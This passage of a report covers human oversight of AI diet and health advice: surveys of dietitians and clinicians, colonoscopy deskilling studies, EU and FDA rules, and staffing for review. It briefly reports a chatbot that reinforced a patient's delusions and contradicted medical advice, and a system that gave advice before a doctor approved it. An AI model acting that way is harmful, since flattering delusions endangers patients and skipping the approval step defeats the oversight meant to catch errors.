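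Better records of chatbot conversations would settle some of the doubts about cause. For *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) had excerpts from their patient's conversations, whereas the doctors in the bromide case had none. The patient, a man in his 30s, had a drug-induced manic episode, and the chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The case did not involve diet, and the drugs make it hard to say how much the chatbot contributed. But it suggests that professionals should ask patients what a chatbot has told them both before and after giving their own advice.

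To estimate how often harm occurs, researchers need a known number of conversations and a sample chosen without regard to complaints. Grow Therapy already has both, and could publish how many randomly selected conversations its clinicians read and in how many they found a harmful reply. A diet service could do the same if its reviewers could see each member's diagnoses and medicines alongside the advice.

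## Surveys of dietitians and other staff, and studies of skill loss

Professionals who review a tool's output, such as Omada's dietitians, can protect users only if they check the output and can still recognise a mistake. The main evidence on whether they check comes from surveys. The closest evidence on whether working with AI weakens their skill comes from colonoscopy, which is very different from dietetics.

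### What dietitians think of AI

Johnson, Hurt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of Registered Dietitian Nutritionists (RDNs) on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed dietitians at the Mayo Clinic, a large American health system. In February and March 2025 they invited all 185 dietitians who worked in a clinical role, and 64 (35%) replied. Participants said how far they agreed with 23 statements about AI, including these:

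| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reduces the time routine tasks take | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| I am comfortable using AI with clinical judgment | 59% | 27% | 14% |
| I am confident in AI's accuracy | 19% | 46% | 35% |
| Dietitians trust AI recommendations | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| I am concerned about AI's errors | 81% | 11% | 8% |
| Patients are likely to trust AI advice | 17% | 44% | 39% |
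| AI could replace dietitians in some tasks | 22% | 20% | 58% |

People who give these answers seem unlikely to approve a draft without reading it. But wariness does not guarantee that they would reject bad advice. The nurses and physicians in Choudhury's experiment rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy but still accepted half of them. Johnson and colleagues also asked about AI in general rather than a particular tool, and did not ask whether participants had used AI or how they checked its output.

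The researchers describe the dietitians as moderately sceptical about introducing AI, with an average score of 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2. That score partly reflects agreement that staff need adequate training, which someone enthusiastic about AI would also support. Dietitians with more than 20 years' experience had the lowest scepticism scores, although the researchers had expected them to be the most sceptical.

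The dietitians may underestimate how much patients trust AI. Only 17% thought patients were likely to trust its advice, yet the laypeople in Shekar's experiment rated even inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. A dietitian who assumes her patients distrust chatbots has less reason to ask whether they have followed a chatbot's advice.

Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in Saudi Arabia in which 62.7% of dietitians used AI in their practice. They also cite a survey in which 52% of dietetics students used generative AI at least weekly, mainly to study, find ideas and revise their writing.

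### Interviews with Turkish dietitians

For *Navigating the AI era in dietetics* (2026), Toprak, Ercakir and Gobel interviewed 16 dietitians in Türkiye in December 2025. Many valued the time AI saved when they looked for research, translated articles or needed a quick answer during a consultation. They also worried about misinformation. One had asked an AI tool a question, compared the answer with a book and found a significant difference.

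Some participants feared for their profession, especially in weight-loss work, where one said people were already getting diet lists from AI. Another said patients brought ChatGPT's answers to appointments and sometimes asked questions as a test. Participants often argued that AI could not replace a dietitian's empathy. Toprak and colleagues suggest that participants may have argued this partly to defend their professional identity.

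One dietitian described using AI when a patient with kidney disease asks whether they can eat pineapple. This is quick, but she then relies on the tool for the kind of knowledge she would need to catch its mistakes. If a chatbot gave her wrong advice about a salt substitute and she asked it to check that advice, it might repeat the error, whereas a book would give her an independent check.

Sixteen volunteers can show a range of views but not how common each view is. Dietitians' answers are also a poor guide to the views of physiotherapists, exercise professionals, diabetes educators and health coaches, who have different training and duties.

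### How much staff say they check

Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked more directly about checking. Between January and March 2026 they surveyed staff who write clinical documents at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 315 people they invited, 46% replied. The analysis covered 126 respondents, who were physicians, residents (doctors in specialist training), nurses and public health specialists. No dietitians took part.

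Fifty-six participants used generative AI for documents at least once a week. Most used ChatGPT, mainly for referral letters and discharge summaries, and almost half used it for patient information. On average, they estimated that they checked 70% of its outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six (64%) had come across a clinically relevant error, one that could have affected a patient's care or safety if uncorrected. Examples included a wrong dose and a missing diagnosis.

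Noticing one error in hundreds of documents was enough for a user to count toward the 64%, so the figure is not an error rate. The other 20 users may have received sound drafts or overlooked the mistakes in them.

Users who trusted AI's accuracy more reported checking a smaller share of its output (a correlation of −0.31). Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less also find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust. Users who had encountered an error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among the rest. The error may have made them more careful, or they may have found it because they were already checking more.

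These users rated AI's accuracy at 44 out of 100 on average, and 73% were concerned about factual errors. Only about one in five participants knew of any guidance from the hospital on using generative AI.

Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that checking only some documents may be sensible if people concentrate on those most likely to be wrong. Suppose a dietitian catches 60% of the errors in the drafts she checks and none in the others. If she checks 70% of drafts at random, she catches 42% of all errors. If she chooses that 70% well, so that the drafts she skips contain only a tenth of the errors, she catches 54%. But she can't choose well when dangerous drafts look like safe ones, as they often do in diet advice.

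### Why people probably check less than they say

The 70% figure is based on respondents' own estimates, and nobody watched them work. Staff know they are supposed to check drafts, so they may overstate how much they do. They may also overestimate because a draft in which they found a mistake is easier to remember than 20 they skimmed. People who are careful with AI may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

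The wording of the question matters too. In a survey of 158 eating disorder researchers, *Conducting Eating Disorder Research in the Era of Generative AI*, nine in ten of those who answered said they took steps to verify what AI produced. A person who only occasionally looks up a doubtful fact could truthfully say the same. "Line by line" is a stricter standard, though people may still interpret it loosely. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the researchers were doing different work from the hospital staff.

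A reviewer can read every line of a draft and still miss an omitted diagnosis, because finding it requires comparing the draft with the patient's record. An honest report of reading every line can therefore overstate how thoroughly the reviewer checked the draft. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which those written by a language model contained more errors than physicians' summaries, mostly because they omitted information.

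Some people may check better than their survey answers suggest. A nurse who compares the medicines and diagnoses in a letter with the record, but skims the rest, might report a low figure despite having checked what matters most. To find out, researchers would have to compare people's answers with software logs that show whether they opened the record, and with the errors left in the final documents.

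### Unaided detection after AI arrived in Polish clinics

A reviewer who checks every draft still needs the skill to recognise an error. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether working with AI weakens such a skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor looks.

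Four Polish centres introduced this software at the end of 2021. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

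The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, when they worked without it. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

The centres' workload changed as well as their use of AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long each inspection of the bowel took.

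Differences between the patients may also have contributed to the fall. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so the sex ratio cannot explain it. The later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. However, adjustment cannot remove unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, calls possible patient differences a major concern.

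Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, about 12 points. If its doctors had done unusually well in those initial three months, a return to their normal rate would look like a loss of skill.

With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before it was introduced. This is puzzling because randomised trials have generally found that AI increases detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials overstated the benefit of AI because using it had already weakened the doctors' unaided work, which served as the comparison. The later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas, or doctors may have been rushed and missed more, with or without AI.

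If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than ability, since three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for an average of 27.6 years. Doctors used to seeing marks on the screen may look less carefully without them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

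Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel lining, including an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more.

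| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did reliably better or worse after the period with AI than before it. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, there was no clear sign that they kept the gain.

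The Norwegian trial is stronger in some ways, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors for longer. But it does not rule out a loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the trial would not have shown a decline in spotting growths smaller than 5 millimetres. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

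The two studies make skill loss a plausible risk but do not establish that it occurs. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both, told Scientific American that researchers need more studies to confirm the effect and that there is no established solution yet.

### What dietitians and coaches could lose

Neither colonoscopy study provides direct evidence about dietitians or coaches, and the surveys of dietitians did not test their skills. Sánchez looked for studies of doctors' unaided diagnosis after they had used AI and found only the Polish one, but his search did not cover dietetics. A decline in the ability to spot small growths on a moving image is also weak evidence that the ability to interview a patient would decline.

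The skill of taking a diet history seems particularly likely to decline. A dietitian asks what someone eats, how they cook it and what they add at the table, then follows up vague answers. If an app supplies a summary of photographed meals, she has less reason to practise this questioning. She might, for example, stop asking what a patient uses instead of salt.

Spotting a contraindication, a reason why a treatment or food is unsafe for a particular person, depends partly on knowledge and partly on habit. A dietitian is unlikely to forget that potassium can be dangerous in advanced kidney disease, but she could more easily lose the habit of checking for kidney disease before she recommends a potassium-based salt substitute, especially if software usually flags the risk. A coach who relies on alerts might similarly stop asking about chest pain when a member finds walking harder.

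New staff may never learn skills that their experienced colleagues risk losing. A student who has always started from an AI-drafted meal plan may have little practice in deciding what to include. Using AI does not always prevent learning, since some participants in the exercise experiment learned from its explanations.

### Why a reviewer needs to be able to do the work

People can sometimes judge work they could not have done. A coach who cannot design a diet for kidney disease can still check its ingredients against a list of forbidden foods. In colonoscopy, as Sánchez notes, the doctor can check a spot the software has marked with little effort, by looking at that part of the bowel. Checking a diagnosis is harder because it takes much the same reasoning as making one.

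Reviewing a meal plan requires checking what it contains and noticing what it leaves out. A dietitian who has not written a plan for years can still compare an ingredient with a diagnosis. It is harder to notice that nobody has asked about the patient's kidneys, because nothing in the draft reminds her to. She is more likely to notice if she would have asked the question herself.

A modest loss of skill could make review useless. The reviewer in the worked example caught 60% of errors and reduced the share of wrong plans from 2% to 1.9%. If her detection rate fell by a fifth, as the Polish doctors' did, she would catch 48%. With the same false alarms and mistakes in her corrections, 2.1% of plans would be wrong after her review, slightly more than the 2% without it.

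Her employer might not notice the change, because she would still approve most drafts and most would still be good. If the developer improved the tool at the same time, patients would receive fewer bad plans even as she became worse at catching bad drafts.

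## What laws and professional standards require of the human

A company that offers health advice may have no legal duty to employ anyone to review it. In both the United States and the European Union, the legal duties of a tool's maker depend mainly on the purpose the maker declares, and many makers of apps and chatbots that advise on food and exercise declare no medical purpose. Dietitians must follow professional standards whatever software they use, but those standards do not protect someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home.

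### Tools that need no human check

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in its January guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), it explains that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even though some may legally be devices.

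A wellness product can make claims that do not mention disease, such as that it encourages healthy eating or helps with weight loss. If it mentions a disease, it can claim only that a healthy lifestyle may help people reduce their risk of the disease or live well with it. One of FDA's examples is software that tracks calories and helps users manage an eating plan, because a balanced diet may help people live well with high blood pressure. A wellness product cannot claim to treat obesity or an eating disorder.

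The product must also be low-risk, but FDA's test for this suits hardware better than advice. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is an implant or uses a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without specific controls. The test does not cover the harm from a recommendation that is wrong for the person who receives it, so an app that recommended potassium-based salt substitutes to everyone with high blood pressure could pass. FDA does warn that a product covered by the policy has not necessarily been shown to be safe or effective.

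The rules that FDA does not intend to enforce for these products include the duty to report injuries. If a wellness company learned that its salt advice had put a customer in hospital, FDA would probably not pursue it for failing to report the injury. This is another reason nobody knows how often such harm occurs.

The maker of a wellness product could probably tell kidney patients not to follow its advice on salt substitutes without losing its wellness status. FDA discusses a glucose sensor whose label rules out use by people with diabetes, and accepts that its maker is making a wellness claim. (The sensor fails the low-risk test because it pierces the skin.) Makers might still hesitate to mention kidney disease in a warning, because when a wristband estimates something like blood pressure, its notifications can suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading but must not name a disease.

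European law makes a similar distinction. The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not cover software for lifestyle and well-being. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale, or if its use appears on a separate list. That list includes deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and setting health insurance prices, but not advising people on diet or exercise. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs an outside assessment, so an app that manages a patient's diabetes would probably be high-risk, and a healthy-eating app would not.

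### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the companies that develop high-risk systems. They must build each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a person to decide on
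- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming automation bias, but being aware of the bias may not prevent it. The doctors in Qazi's first trial did worse with flawed advice despite their training in AI. A developer that only described automation bias in the user manual would be relying on the weakest available remedy. Regulators could demand more, because Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it.

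A coach who monitors a dashboard could satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because it does not require a person to approve each output. It also does not say that the overseer must be a health professional. It requires confirmation by two people only for systems that identify individuals remotely from biometric data, such as their faces.

Article 26 applies to organisations, such as hospitals, that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. A coach who can read dangerous advice but can do nothing about it lacks the authority that Article 26 requires.

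The law is less clear on whether a hospital may give a dietitian 30 seconds to approve each meal plan. She could argue that "support" includes enough time, but the Act sets no minimum time, maximum workload or required hit rate. She might have a stronger complaint if the hospital withheld her patients' diagnoses from the software. Article 26 requires organisations to ensure that the input data they control is relevant to the system's purpose, and a kidney diagnosis is plainly relevant to a diet plan.

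These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The second date applies to most medical advice on diet. Article 26 will never apply to the woman with kidney disease when she uses an app at home, because the Act does not count private individuals as deployers. Under a separate rule, companies must make clear to people that they are talking to an AI system, but she cannot tell from this whether its advice is safe.

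### How FDA treats software that advises professionals

American law also excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from the body.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
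4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Because of the third criterion, FDA considers software that makes medical recommendations to patients a device, although it may choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low. FDA counts people as health professionals if they hold a licence, registration or certificate from a governing body to provide health care. A tool for dietitians could therefore meet the criterion, but the same tool might not if its maker intended it for coaches without such a credential.

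The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) dealt with automation bias mainly under the third criterion. The agency argued that professionals are more likely to accept an answer without considering other information when software gives them a single answer rather than a list. Software that produced a specific treatment plan for a patient therefore failed the criterion and counted as a device. The same applied to software for urgent decisions, because people have less time to think.

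FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, replaced the 2022 guidance. It still warns of commission and omission errors, but it puts the warning under the fourth criterion and leaves out the argument about single answers. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this a significant departure from the 2022 position.

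Cooley also criticises FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single paper from 2004, before smartphones were widely used. The citation is thin, but newer experiments support the general concern. They give less support to the 2022 argument that lists are safer. In Spitzer and colleagues' radiology experiment, doctors were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the output listed alternative diagnoses. FDA may therefore have lost little protection by dropping the preference for lists.

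It is unclear how the new policy applies to meal plans, because several plans may suit the same patient. One of FDA's examples is software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment, and a professional should then review, revise and finalise the plan. This suggests FDA would tolerate a single draft meal plan on the same terms. A developer who wanted more certainty could offer the dietitian several plans to choose from.

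### Whether the professional can really review the advice

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining what their software is for, what information it uses and how they built and tested it. Each of the software's recommendations should also come with the relevant facts about the patient and a note of anything missing. In one example, software that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the guidelines and whether any expected information was absent from the record.

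A meal-plan tool that followed this example could help a dietitian. It might display "No kidney function result on file" beside a plan containing potassium chloride. This would prompt her to ask about kidney function, which she might otherwise forget to do when given a finished draft.

FDA's rules would not discourage a developer from giving the software a single laboratory result, such as a potassium level, because the agency treats it as ordinary medical information. Software that analyses continuous glucose readings, by contrast, is a device. FDA also lists warnings about conflicts between a drug and a patient's disease as a function that can fall outside device regulation. A warning to dietitians about salt substitutes and kidney disease would be very similar.

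However, the fourth criterion concerns whether the software lets a professional review the advice, and the professional may still not review it properly. In its examples of software that meets the criterion, FDA assumes that the professional will have enough time and training, except when a decision is urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Planning next week's meals is hardly urgent, but the dietitian has only 30 seconds per plan because of her employer's quota, and the guidance does not address that kind of pressure.

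Green's objection to oversight policies also applies to this exclusion. The software is excluded from device regulation partly because a professional can check it, but nobody has to show that professionals catch its errors. The FDA says developers may in some cases need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. A test with planted errors would be better evidence, because a dietitian may understand an explanation and still miss an error about potassium.

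### FDA's questions about generative AI

According to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the American market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking for comments on how it should regulate such devices. The paper creates no new duties. Comments were due by 19 October, and Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds.

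Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an FDA proposal to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency might also evaluate devices in a way that resembles how doctors qualify to practise. It is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

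Two of FDA's questions apply directly to diet chatbots. One is how to assess a conversation that starts with information and ends by directing the user to act. A user might begin by asking what sodium does and finish with a brand of salt substitute to buy, so testing each answer separately could miss the danger. The other is whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes advice to patients any less directive. The agency acknowledges that some users may be unable to recognise wrong outputs and may rely on them to their detriment, as the woman with kidney disease might.

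Relying more on monitoring would be risky if it meant waiting for complaints or auditing random conversations, since neither is likely to reveal rare errors quickly. The FDA could reduce this risk by requiring companies to keep testing their products with simulated kidney patients after release.

### State laws on patient messages and therapy

Since January 2025, California has required health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices to state in a disclaimer when generative AI has produced a message about a patient's health. The message must also explain how to contact a human provider or another suitable person. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. The rule does not cover administrative messages, such as appointment reminders, or chatbots that people use independently of a health provider.

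A clinic can leave out both the disclaimer and the contact instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption encourages clinics to arrange a review, which is useful if the reviewer catches errors. But the law does not define how thorough the review must be, so a clinic could claim the exemption for drafts that a doctor barely checked. If the faulty drafts that doctors approved in Biro's experiment had been real messages in California, patients could have received the errors with no notice that AI was involved.

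In the study by König and colleagues, labelling a text as AI-written made little difference to readers' trust, so losing the disclaimer may matter less than it seems. Keeping the disclosure even after review and recording whether the reviewer opened the patient's record would give better protection.

Some states have stricter rules for mental health care. Illinois prohibits AI from conducting therapy with clients or making therapeutic decisions, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care. These rules could affect tools that advise people with eating disorders, because a diet plan may be part of their psychiatric treatment. But the Illinois law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, so it might not apply to a weight-loss chatbot that gives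 someone with an eating disorder a calorie target.

### What professional bodies expect of dietitians

Professional standards come closer to requiring a check of each plan. In its advice document *Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2024), CHCPBC, the college that licenses dietitians in British Columbia, allows them to use AI to draft meal plans but tells them to review the results. The dietitian remains responsible for providing evidence-based care that suits the client. The college also warns that dietitians who rely heavily on AI may make less effort to maintain their own knowledge, and that AI may make dietitians feel competent in areas where they are not.

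According to CHCPBC, a trained dietitian must "ensure that the AI output is correct and complete". This is demanding because the dietitian must also notice that nobody asked about kidney disease. The college suggests asking the AI for references and judging their quality. That could expose an invented claim, but it would not necessarily help with the salt substitute, because the software could cite sound trials and WHO's recommendation, and the dietitian would still have to notice that neither applies to this patient.

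The British Dietetic Association's *Digital Vision*, its plan for digital work until 2029, also calls for the responsible professional to monitor AI regularly for accuracy and effectiveness, and notes that professionals remain accountable. British dietitians cannot avoid technology altogether, because their regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council, has required them since 2023 to use digital methods to improve care. A dietitian may therefore have to work with a tool that her employer chose and still answer for the advice she gives with it.

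The British Dietetic Association's *Accountability and Delegation Guidance* (2025) allows dietitians to delegate a task only to a colleague with the knowledge, skills and experience to do it safely, and requires them to keep supervising that colleague. The dietitian remains accountable for the decision to delegate. If the dietitian delegated properly, the colleague is responsible for completing the task and owes the patient a duty of care.

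The guidance covers people and does not mention AI, but it is a useful comparison. When a dietitian has an assistant write a meal plan, some of the responsibility passes to the assistant. None passes to software, because software cannot owe a patient a duty of care or answer to a regulator, so she has more reason to check its work herself. She also needs evidence that the software is competent at this particular task, as she would for a new assistant.

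The BDA guidance applies more directly when a dietitian asks an assistant to review AI drafts. The dietitian is expected to manage the risks and provide a way to report problems, and the assistant to be competent and confident in the task and raise any concerns. An assistant who does not know that potassium is dangerous in kidney disease should not be the only person to check plans for kidney patients. A service that follows the guidance would have the assistant send certain cases to the dietitian instead of approving every plan alone.

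*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Resource Guide* (Murofushi, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives American dietitians practical advice on using AI responsibly in practice and research. A joint task force of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and the American Society for Nutrition published it. The academy's announcement, *Academy and ASN Joint Task Force Publishes Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Resource Guide* (2026), presents the guide as a starting point and highlights questions such as how a tool works, whether anyone has reviewed it for bias and how it fits with professional standards. These questions can help a dietitian choose a tool, but a well-chosen tool can still recommend the wrong food to a particular patient.

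These professional texts are clearer about who is responsible than about how much time and information that person needs. BDA notes that healthcare organisations are answerable in court if they breach their legal duties, so an employer cannot assume that the dietitian's signature protects it.

### How the rules classify the salt substitute advice

The same suggestion to use a potassium-based salt substitute can fall under different rules depending on the tool. The table shows which rules are likely to apply to four tools, though a regulator could decide differently about a particular product.

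| Tool that makes the suggestion | EU AI Act | FDA | Who must check the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot with no medical purpose | Not high-risk | Not a device | Nobody |
| Healthy-eating app | Not high-risk | General wellness product | Nobody |
| App that claims to treat high blood pressure | Probably high-risk | Device | Nobody has to approve each answer, but the EU will require human oversight of the system |
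| Software that drafts plans for a dietitian | Probably high-risk | Not a device if it meets the four criteria | The dietitian, under professional standards |

The substitute is equally dangerous to the woman with kidney disease whichever tool recommends it, but she has the least protection when she uses one of the first two. A company can also move its product to a less strict category by changing its claims. If the maker of the third app promised only that eating less salt may help people live well with high blood pressure, the FDA might treat the app as a wellness product, even if its answers stayed the same.

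Even a stricter classification would not protect her if her healthy husband asked the question and cooked for both of them, unless the dietitian or the software asked who else would eat the food.

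## Designing roles, workloads and staffing

Neither European law nor the professional standards limit how many meal plans a dietitian may review in an hour, so each service has to set its own workload. It also has to choose which advice a person should review and who may stop the tool. Support for the possible measures ranges from randomised experiments to simple arithmetic, and hardly any of it comes from dietetics.

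### Sorting requests by risk

A service can save its reviewers' time for the advice most likely to do serious harm. One way is to sort requests into three levels:

| Request | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General advice that is safe for almost anyone | The tool answers at once, and staff read a random sample | How to season food with herbs |
| Personal advice for someone who has kidney disease or an eating disorder, takes insulin or is pregnant | A professional approves the advice before delivery | A weekly menu for the woman with kidney disease |
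| A request that needs a person | The tool gives any emergency instructions and hands the conversation to a professional | Chest pain on walks, or how much insulin to skip |

Ordinary advice can harm every group on the second level, not only people with kidney disease or an eating disorder. If someone who takes insulin eats less or walks further without changing the dose, their blood sugar can fall dangerously, and much weight-loss advice is unsuitable during pregnancy.

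Sorting users by diagnosis fails when the tool has no record of the diagnosis. The woman who asked how to cut down on salt never mentioned her kidneys, so the tool would have treated her question as general. A service therefore needs rules for topics as well as for people. Before it names a potassium-based salt substitute, the tool should ask whether the user, or anyone who shares their meals, has kidney disease or takes a medicine that makes potassium risky. If the user is unsure, the tool can leave out the substitute and still recommend herbs and fresh ingredients. Some healthy users would then miss a useful product, and the tool could still recommend the substitute to people with undiagnosed kidney disease.

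There are strong medical reasons to treat these groups differently. The support for using such sorting to organise review is weaker, though at least one large payer does something similar. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, which pays for the diabetes prevention course. In *Medicare Diabetes Prevention Program (MDPP)*, a question-and-answer page for organisations that run the course, CMS explains that it excludes people with end-stage kidney disease because they typically need more complex care than the coaches, who do not need clinical experience, can provide. The filter is coarse, since people with advanced kidney disease that has not reached the end stage can still join.

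The best evidence on approval before delivery comes from the test of Google's g-AMIE, and it is mixed. Raters found that the system had given individual advice before a doctor could approve it in 10% of the conversations. Based on the percentages that Vedadi and colleagues report, the supervising doctors' edits improved the diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. A service should therefore test whether its system withholds advice until it is approved, and give the approver a narrow job. A dietitian could compare the plan with the patient's diagnoses and medicines, ask any questions that were missed, and otherwise leave a sound plan unchanged.

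### Who does what, and who can stop the tool

Sorting only helps if the right person receives each case and can act on it. A coaching service might divide the work like this:

| Role | Main tasks | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Support worker | Answers practical questions, passes on complaints and worrying messages | The tool for one member |
| Health coach | Motivates members, reviews flagged messages that need no clinical knowledge | The tool for one member |
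| Dietitian | Approves advice for high-risk members, reviews clinical cases, takes handovers | The tool for one member, or one topic for everyone |
| Clinical safety lead | Sets the sorting rules, measures reviewers' hit rate, investigates harm, approves changes | The whole tool |
| Developer | Builds the rules and keeps the records, reports every change before release | The whole tool, in an emergency |

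Being able to stop a single topic matters because people hesitate to shut down a whole service over one bad message. A dietitian who sees a salt substitute in a kidney patient's plan could switch off that recommendation for every member within a minute, while the tool continued to give other advice, such as suggesting walks. Only the safety lead should be able to switch the recommendation back on. If a stop proves needless, some members miss a useful tip for a few hours, which is less serious than the hospital admission that a delay could cause.

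The safety lead should not report to a manager whose bonus depends on growth, because that manager would have a reason to keep a faulty tool running. Developers should be required to tell the organizations using their tools about any changes. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), for example, says nobody told it that its chatbot had begun to generate new answers. Coaches should pass clinical questions to a dietitian, as the professional rules on delegation imply.

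These powers follow from Sterz and colleagues' condition that an overseer must be able to change what happens, and from incidents like NEDA's. That is a reasonable basis for a design, but it is not experimental evidence that one division of authority catches more errors than another.

### Staffing 60,000 messages a day

Suppose a coaching service sends 60,000 messages a day, and each reviewer has six productive hours a day. Spending 30 seconds on every message would take 500 hours, or about 83 reviewers. If staff instead read only the 2% of messages that software flags, plus a random 0.5%, they would read 1,500 a day. At four minutes each, this would take 100 hours, or about 17 reviewers.

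A post here means one person on duty each day. If the service runs every day of the year and each employee works 220 days, it needs about 138 employees for full review or 28 for triage with a random sample.

The saving can lead to many missed errors. The table uses the earlier invented figures, in which 60 of the messages are harmful, hurried reviewers catch half of the harmful messages they read, and careful reviewers catch 80%.

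| Arrangement | Hours a day | Posts | Harmful messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything, 30 seconds each | 500 | 83 | 30 |
| Software flags 2%, including 90% of harmful messages | 100 | 17 | 17 |
| Software flags 2%, including half of harmful messages | 100 | 17 | 36 |
| Software flags 2%, including a quarter of harmful messages | 100 | 17 | 48 |
| Software flags 5%, including three quarters of harmful messages | 220 | 37 | 24 |

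With good triage, 17 people miss fewer harmful messages than 83 hurried people reviewing every message. If the software finds only a quarter of the harmful messages, the smaller team misses 18 more a day than full review would, or about 6,600 more a year. The random sample is too small to reveal this quickly, so the service should test the software with planted harmful messages before it cuts any jobs. If the software performs poorly, the service can lower the threshold for flagging. In the last row of the table, this takes 20 more jobs than the basic triage but fewer than half as many as full review.

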